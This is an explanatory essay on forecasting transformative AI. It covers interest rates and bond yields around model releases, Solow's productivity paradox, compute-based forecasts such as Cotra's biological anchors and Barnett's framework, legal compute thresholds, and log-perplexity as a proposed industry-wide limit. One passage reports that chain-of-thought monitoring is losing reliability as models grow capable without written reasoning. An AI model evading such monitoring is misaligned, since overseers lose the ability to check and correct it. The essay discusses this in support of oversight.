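A risk of extinction also raises interest rates, because it raises *ρ*. People who doubt that they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save for that time. Interest rates therefore have an advantage over share prices, which might rise if investors expected AI to make companies rich and fall if they expected it to kill everyone. Even good news about growth can lower share prices, since higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

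In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either TAI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. But the calculation with 31 percent assumes that investors are certain. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that either extinction or extreme abundance will make a bond payment worthless to them within 30 years. They will pay about 10 percent less for a 30-year bond, which raises its yield, or annual return, by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would add about 2.3 points. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't regard TAI as nearly certain, but ordinary changes in saving or government borrowing could hide the effect of a 10 percent chance.

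Interest rates respond to expected growth, but only loosely. Chow and colleagues compared professional forecasts of growth with the yields on inflation-linked bonds, which show real rates directly. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth over the next decade, real rates were about 0.6 points higher. Differences in expected growth accounted for about a quarter of the variation in real rates. In a larger sample, which covered up to 89 countries and relied on inflation forecasts, the effect was about 0.2 points and accounted for 1 percent of the variation. Their estimates of *θ* from changes over time averaged about 0.5. At that value, growth of 30 percent would imply a real rate of 16 percent, which is still extraordinary. But all this evidence comes from economies that grew at ordinary rates.

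Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals for the effect of mortality. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A society that feared extinction might behave differently. One critic argued that people should plan for the futures in which they survive, because their savings won't matter in the others.

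### Bond yields around AI releases

The best test so far found the opposite of what the formula suggests. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

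Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier or later at about the same time. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases that brought good news about the pace of progress, but not around the other 13. To check that this wasn't chance, they compared the release dates with thousands of random sets of dates. They also controlled for economic surprises and other news. The direction of the result stayed the same whichever three dates they dropped, although dropping some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

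Taken literally, a simple version of the theory implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of extinction or a post-scarcity society by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines add up to almost 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

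AI might enrich shareholders while workers, who hold safer assets, expect to earn less. The workers would then save more and push interest rates down. In a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Rates might also fall because the gains go to wealthy households, which save much of what they receive. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields mean lower expected growth. They and a co-author have proposed that faster growth would make US government debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

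The type of release may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the yields alone can't show that.

Interest rates probably carry information about AI before GDP does, but nobody knows how to interpret it. A fall in rates could mean that investors expect less growth, more inequality or safer government debt. Rates also may not rise if AI keeps inventing the kind of new goods Trammell describes, because an extra dollar stays valuable even to the rich when there are new things they badly want. A transformation might therefore not show up in either growth statistics or bond markets. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations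 of growth had not shown up in interest rates, on the podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### Solow's remark and the economy of 2026

By late 2026, AI systems could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but growth statistics showed no comparable jump. World output grew by a little over 3 percent in 2025, about as fast as in 2024. US labour productivity has recently grown by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year, faster than in the 2010s but well within its historical range.

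Businesses use AI much less than its abilities might suggest. About a quarter of US businesses used it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of the companies surveyed reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. Even rapid adoption might be hard to see in GDP. The middle scenario for 2030 by Korinek, Jones and colleagues has a total productivity gain of about 3 percent. Spread over four years, this would add less than one percentage point to growth each year.

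In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade. Such delays occur partly because companies need time to reorganise and partly because of measurement error. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which statisticians fail to count much of what companies invest in new ways of working.

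Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising the company around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent, which understates what the company produced because the new system is also valuable. If that system later lets the same 100 employees make 120 units a year, measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the true gain.

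Solow's remark is therefore a reason not to dismiss AI just because growth is normal, but it doesn't imply that growth will explode. The computer boom added only one or two percentage points to US productivity growth before fading. Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth only slowly because of bottlenecks, which they call "weak links". If a job consists of two equally long tasks and a machine does one of them instantly, a worker can do at most twice as much. Spread over 20 years, that doubling adds about 3.5 percent a year. This would be a remarkable boom, but it would meet none of the thresholds for TAI.

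## Training compute as a predictor of transformative AI

AI affects GDP only once people use it, whereas developers have to pay for training compute before a model exists. If forecasters knew how much compute it takes to train a transformative model and how fast developers' access to compute was growing, they could calculate when one could be trained. The growth is fairly easy to measure. Forecasters have mostly based their estimates of the amount required on the human brain.

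### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to match the human retina, which detects edges and movement, and scaled it up to about 10 trillion calculations per second for the whole brain. From the trend in computing prices, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Ten years later he raised his estimate to 100 trillion and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

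The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. In 1999, he predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2020.

Supercomputers passed Moravec's original figure in the early 2000s, well ahead of his date, but they were far less intelligent than people. Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. According to Barnett's framework for Epoch AI, a leading AI chip in 2023 cost about $30,000 and did at most 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil had predicted.

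Both men estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. But a computer as fast as a brain is of little use without the right program. Developers now create programs by training them, which takes far more computation than running them for an hour or a day.

### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She compared model training to six biological or partly biological quantities, which she called anchors.

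The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), the total is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because models learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors, at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per second for roughly a billion years.

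The other four anchors start from the brain's speed and use a formula:

*training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points*

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much as a person does in one second. The length of a data point, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This may be only a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for learning to run a company. The number of data points rises with the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

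With a medium horizon, the model does 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second and each data point lasts about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. Cotra's median of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP then implies about 10<sup>14</sup> data points. The genome anchor uses the same formula but assumes horizons of years. It gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

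| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (hours to decades) | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
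| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10<sup>28</sup> rather than 10<sup>27</sup> because Cotra reduced the probability of very low requirements. She reasoned that if a few million dollars' worth of computation were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. She chose the weights by judgment.

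### Working out a date

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the training. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.

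A simplified version uses the medium-horizon requirement and a single halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms. Suppose that a developer spends $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and that a dollar buys 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The calculation is then:

1. The developer can afford 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>18</sup> = 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.
2. Five years of better algorithms have halved the requirement twice, from 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> to 7.5 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP.
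3. The requirement is 7.5 million times what the developer can afford, a gap of almost 23 doublings.
4. Spending closes the gap by 0.5 doublings a year, cheaper computation by 0.4 and better algorithms by 0.4, or 1.3 in total.
5. Closing it takes about 17.6 years, so the model becomes affordable around 2043.

Cotra's full model allows for much larger compute requirements and for trends that level off. It gave a 10 percent chance that the computation would be affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. She rounded her median for TAI to 2050.

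In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she had come to think that training over short horizons might be enough. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI. That last change had nothing to do with compute, so forecasters don't always change their dates in response to new data.

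### Barnett's compute-based forecast

Barnett's 2023 framework uses four similar inputs: the compute needed to train TAI, growth in spending, growth in compute per dollar, and progress in algorithms. He argued that compute limits AI more than data does. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by training data, and developers get the best results by increasing parameters and data at about the same rate. A hundred times more compute therefore requires only ten times more data. He also thought compute might drive progress in algorithms, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

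His main innovation was to estimate the compute required without reference to the human brain. He reasoned that if nobody can distinguish a model's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, the model must be at least as competent as they are. He used the trend in text-prediction error to estimate how much training a model would need before a judge required a very long text to tell its writing from a person's. He thought fewer than 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would probably be enough to imitate people over texts longer than a typical scientific paper. This is roughly an upper limit, since a model might do useful work without imitating anyone. His own estimate was centred on 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP with the algorithms of 2023, give or take three orders of magnitude.

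He thought TAI would probably arrive within 15 years if nothing delayed AI. His 47 percent chance of TAI before 2043 was lower because it allowed for regulation, other delays and errors in the model. He considered 2029 the most likely year, but gave a 22 percent chance that TAI would not arrive before 2100.

Barnett defines TAI by a 30 percent jump in world output or energy use, or by a collapse in population, but his model predicts when someone could train a sufficiently capable system. A commenter objected that the first such system might be expensive to run, and better than people at some tasks but worse at others, so years or decades could pass between training it and a jump in output or energy use.

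Barnett accepted that he had neglected the question. He replied that the long tail of his distribution was meant to cover such delays, and that a human-level system would probably not be expensive to run. His figures support the second point. Running a brain's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for an hour takes 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which costs $9 at his price of 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar. He expected the true cost to be lower, partly because office work might need only the equivalent of the cerebral cortex, which does perhaps a fifth of the brain's computation.

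This is a good answer on cost, but it doesn't deal with uneven abilities. A system that costs $9 an hour but can't do one essential part of a job may replace few workers. Barnett also defines the compute requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before TAI, so any delay between a capable model and the jump in output appears only as a larger requirement. If training runs grow fourfold a year, a five-year delay multiplies the requirement by about 1,000. But his figure of 10<sup>32</sup> is largely an estimate of what a model needs to do intellectual work, which is a different quantity.

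The training run itself would add almost nothing to world energy use. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Barnett's requirement would fall to about 1.4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2029. Chips that did 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule would use about 8 TWh for that, while a 30 percent jump in world energy use would be 54,000 TWh. Nearly all of the jump would have to come from people or AI systems using the model afterwards.

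### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. He expected new methods to change the amount of computation required in ways that a steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find better ones first.

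Cotra's report partly allows for this. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible with a certain amount of computation, and training one huge model with 2020 methods is an unusually crude way to achieve it. Her result can therefore be read as a loose upper limit on the date of TAI, and Cotra thought her model underestimated the chance of TAI in the long run because researchers would find other ways to build it. But people mostly remembered her median of 2050, which reads as a central estimate rather than an upper limit.

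In another defence, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He also thinks that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has occurred, since AI has improved fairly smoothly as developers added computation.

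*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that the chance of errors cancelling out doesn't make the estimates reliable. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. If one of a method's estimates rests on the nervous systems of worms, readers should doubt its other estimates too. Averaging several methods reduces random error, but it doesn't help if none of them measures the right thing.

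Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late and that the anchors were a weak basis for estimating how much compute transformative AI would require. But his alternative gave forecasters nothing to update each year. They could update the growth projections in Cotra's model, which makes it possible to identify where her forecast went wrong.

### Which inputs were wrong

The table compares her inputs with later estimates.

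| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimate | Effect on her date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Rises about 30% a year | About 200% a year | Much too late |
| Largest training run | $20 million in 2020, $1 billion in 2025 | $4.6 million for GPT-3, $400 million for GPT-4.5 | Slightly too early |
| Computation per dollar | Rises about 32% a year | 35–60% a year | Slightly too late |
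| Length of training runs | Left out | Increased | Too late |

Cotra was roughly right about how fast spending would grow up to 2025, although her starting estimate was too high. The cost of OpenAI's largest known training runs grew about 2.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5, while her figures imply about 2.2-fold.

Forecasters who made their predictions two years later did much worse. According to a discussion of *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, the median forecaster in the 2022 tournament on existential risks expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million. GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in 2022, and the cost of training GPT-4.5 passed the 2030 forecast five years early. Hadshar put the superforecasters' estimates of spending, prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, which reduced the chance that the required computation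 would be affordable by 2100 to 60 percent and moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090.

Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't work directly on a task that no model can yet do. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

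Alexander blames the choice of task, arguing that progress is slower on an easy task, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, than at the frontier. This can't be the whole explanation, because a later study by Erdil and Besiroglu found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition had halved about every nine months, which is not far from the later estimate for AI in general. Cotra's source seems to have underestimated progress even on its own task, and her adjustment made the error larger.

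In the simplified example, the date changes as follows if algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year since 2020, if affordable computation grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025, or if both happen.

| Inputs changed | Year the model becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2043 |
| Computation only | 2035 |
| Algorithms only | 2032 |
| Both | 2030 |

These dates depend on the medium-horizon requirement, and nobody has observed whether that requirement is correct. Alexander still presents the result as encouraging, because correcting two inputs, or even algorithmic progress alone, would have made the forecast look prescient. He relies on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which updated a related model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson's model added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research and predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

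A large part of the shift in Crox's forecast came from a new guess about how much computation full automation requires, not from measured trends. Effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, had been growing about 12-fold a year rather than the 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. Correcting the growth rates moved the forecast date only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also reduced the computation needed for full automation from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. He did so because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, a figure he acknowledged was hard to establish.

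Some critics noticed the forecast's weaknesses early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that it depended mostly on the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, and briefly added that Cotra had very little evidence for her estimate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that she had used single values for such inputs when she should have used ranges, which made her too confident. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect.

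Forecasters still disagree most about how much training compute transformative AI would require. One commenter on the comparison with the tournament kept Cotra's other inputs, substituted a requirement they found more reasonable and got a median of about 2030. But fast growth makes this disagreement less important than it was. In the simplified example, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about 2.6 years with the original inputs and by one year with the corrected ones.

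Cotra's lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has already been roughly tested. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 were equivalent to about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of training with 2022 algorithms. Matching them with 2020 algorithms would have taken about nine times as much compute, or roughly 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, which is Cotra's median for this anchor. If effective compute has kept growing 12-fold a year, the best models of late 2026 are at around 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms. They are far more capable than any 2020 model, but economic growth is still normal. Either the lifetime anchor is too low for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, or the economic effects are delayed, and it isn't possible to tell which from FLOP counts alone.

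### Why a count of FLOP has come to say less

Even a correct count of training FLOP is less informative about a model than it was in 2020. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, reaching a given level of performance in 2026 takes about 1/700 as much training compute as it did in 2020. Forecasters try to correct for this by using effective compute, but they have to infer efficiency from how well models perform, so effective compute is partly a measure of capability. It also relies on the assumption that better algorithms act like a multiplier on computation, which Crox notes may be wrong.

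Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, makes total training compute harder to interpret. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every word of a text, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether its answer was right. One commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* estimated that reinforcement learning yields between 1,000 and a million times less information per FLOP than pretraining. Even if that is exaggerated, adding the two together is misleading. Training a model to reason might add 5 percent to a developer's total compute and improve the model more than a 50 percent increase in pretraining would.

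Models also use computation while answering. If a model uses 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, a 500-token answer takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, while one that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10<sup>16</sup>. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same for both.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* treats this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Each earlier GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Ranking models by training compute alone would therefore have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Alexander considers the change too small to matter over the 12 orders of magnitude in Cotra's forecast. He is probably right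 about a forecast for 2050, but the change matters a great deal when comparing two models from the same year.

Chips complicate the count further because the amount of work in a FLOP varies. The 2023 chip's figure of 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second assumes 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. With 16-bit numbers and no shortcut, the same chip does about a quarter as many. In 2020, Cotra expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time sixfold improvement within five to ten years. Lower precision would contribute a factor of about two. Keeping memory closer to the processor would contribute a factor of about three, because moving data accounted for most of a chip's cost. Keeping memory closer makes each operation cheaper without changing the number of operations, so a count of FLOP doesn't include that gain.

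The cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen many-fold each year. This excludes the cost of training, and the fall reflects cheaper chips and smaller models as well as better algorithms. It suggests that an ability that only the most expensive systems have today may be cheap in a year or two.

Outsiders also struggle to find out how much computation a developer has used. Crox had to estimate the size of two leading models from the prices their developers charged, so a lower profit margin could have looked like a smaller model.

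### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute as a warning sign. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. Developers whose models exceed it must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework.

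The main criticism is that a fixed threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer in 2026 can match a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2023 with about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, far below either threshold. A small model built for a dangerous purpose might never come near the thresholds. Neither law counts the computation a model uses while answering customers.

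Supporters of compute thresholds value them mostly because, before training starts and anyone can test the model, a developer already knows roughly how much computation it will use. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

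## Text-prediction error as a shared measure of model capability

Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability. A model's error in predicting text measures what the training achieved more directly than compute does. Barnett used this error in 2023 to estimate how much training transformative AI would need. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that rival developers use the same measure to agree on limits to AI progress.

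He chose log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Lower values mean better predictions. Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss, or just loss.

### How to calculate log-perplexity

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate." The error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. It is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and grows as the probability falls. Log-perplexity is the average error over all the tokens in the test:

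*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p<sub>T</sub>) ÷ T*

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose the test is a scrap of computer code, "for i in range," and the model has already read "for."

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Error (−ln *p*) | Bits needed (−log₂ *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
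| for | i | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| for i | in | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| for i in | range | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Total | | | 2.30 | 3.32 |

The log-perplexity is 2.30 ÷ 3, or about 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

The last column of the table gives the length of the shortest code for each token. If a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model, the sender can use short codes for tokens to which the model assigns a high probability and long codes for unlikely ones, and the receiver can decode them by running the model too. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one quarter takes two.

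The code for a single token can't be a third of a bit long, but arithmetic coding gets around this by encoding many tokens together. According to Greene's *Compression and Intelligence* (2026), it comes within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum for long texts. A model that predicts the text better therefore produces a smaller file. Log-perplexity is the average number of bits per token multiplied by 0.69, which converts from base-2 to natural logarithms.

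Compressing text well requires finding its regularities. Grammar alone is enough to predict many words. But when a text contains a function followed by its result, a model can reliably predict the result only by working out what the function does.

Compression contests also count the size of the program that unpacks the file. In *tufazip* (He, 2026), a small neural network compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million bytes, or about 0.84 bits per byte, including the decoder and the trained weights the network started with. Log-perplexity does not count the size of the model, so a huge model could score well by memorising the test. Testers therefore need text that the developer has kept out of training.

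*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that language models' average benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as they compress text better. But *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that if a model of a common type predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, it must get another sequence wrong despite very low perplexity. This is a good reason not to judge a particular answer's correctness by perplexity. It matters less for an average over a large body of ordinary text, where such sequences may be rare.

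### OpenAI's figures

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this left open how to measure their speed. Pachocki proposed a way to measure it on 22 November.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the seemingly separate techniques for developing different AI abilities mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress in compression. If so, log-perplexity should remain a useful measure even when AI systems do most of the work of developing new models.

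OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The published figures are for base models, which have only been pretrained, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The first column of numbers below comes from Pachocki's essay, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises it, and the other columns are calculated from the first.

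| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.70–0.68 | 2.01–1.97 | 50–51% |

The typical probability is a geometric mean, so small differences in it compound over a long text. The rise from 40 to 47 percent between GPT-4 and a model that solves open mathematical problems is therefore larger than it may seem. Over a program of 1,000 tokens, the better model gives the correct text a probability about 10<sup>65</sup> times higher. It would also compress the program to a file about a sixth smaller.

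Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He also thinks advances in pretraining methods could come as fast as the recent mathematical results did, perhaps as soon as 2027.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a serious problem for forecasting. OpenAI matched 0.76 with major mathematics only after the event, and nobody has a theory that predicts what a model at 0.69 will be able to do. Steps of equal size could also have very different effects, such as the 0.08 improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and an improvement from 0.76 to 0.68. Log-perplexity therefore has the same weakness as training compute in Cotra's forecast, since the trend doesn't show what level transformative AI requires.

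### The proposed limits

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set further limits in the same way.

An earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), helps explain why he chose a measure of pretraining. OpenAI's main method for checking whether its models behave as intended is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining had made models much smarter even when they wrote out no reasoning. A limit on log-perplexity would restrain what models can do without written reasoning, which this method misses.

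OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman followed with an essay on 30 November. They proposed that developers agree on limits, revised over time, on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. They named Pachocki's measure as a possible yardstick and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, despite the competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside body to verify compliance.

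### The acceleration of 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast, after a break in the trend in February 2026.

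The table shows how much an extrapolation depends on the chosen rate. The middle row is a rough average for the whole period from GPT-4, in March 2023, to a model at 0.76 in the autumn of 2026.

| Rate used | Fall per year | Time to fall by 0.15 | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 6.8 years | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| GPT-4 to autumn 2026 | 0.042 | 3.6 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
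| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 1 year | 5 months | 6 months |

Pachocki's range could therefore be a few months or several years away. The fastest rate can't last long, because it would bring log-perplexity from 0.76 to zero in less than five years. A model at zero would predict every token of unfamiliar code with certainty, which is impossible because some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as the names they choose. The loss must level off somewhere above zero, but nobody knows at what value.

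A straight line also fits the earlier years badly. Between late 2022 and February 2026, the line falls by only about 0.07, while OpenAI's loss fell by more than that between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

The change in 2026 has several possible explanations, and they imply different futures:

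- **A backlog.** gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a user of the forum LessWrong, criticised METR's analysis for leaving out what gw considers the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, Brockman described a new model, code-named Spud, as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements at once, and then used the computing power it had accumulated for several larger training runs. The fast rate should fade once the backlog is gone.
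- **Faster research.** AI systems now do a growing share of the work of developing new models. If they have made pretraining research faster, the new rate could continue for some time or even increase.
- **Measurement.** The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and recent models have trained on more code, which would help them on a test made of code.

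The backlog explanation fits the timing best, since it accounts for both the flat years and the sudden fall. The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2, which gw estimates at five or six months, would also have been long enough for a large training run. The other explanations could still be true, because a developer could catch up on old work while AI sped up new work. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

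### Different tokens and private code

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and this alone can change log-perplexity. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Anthropic's tokens each contain less text and are easier to predict, so its models would appear closer to any limit based on error per token.

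Suppose two developers test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of code.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 325 |
| Log-perplexity (error per token) | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Total error | 190 | 195 |
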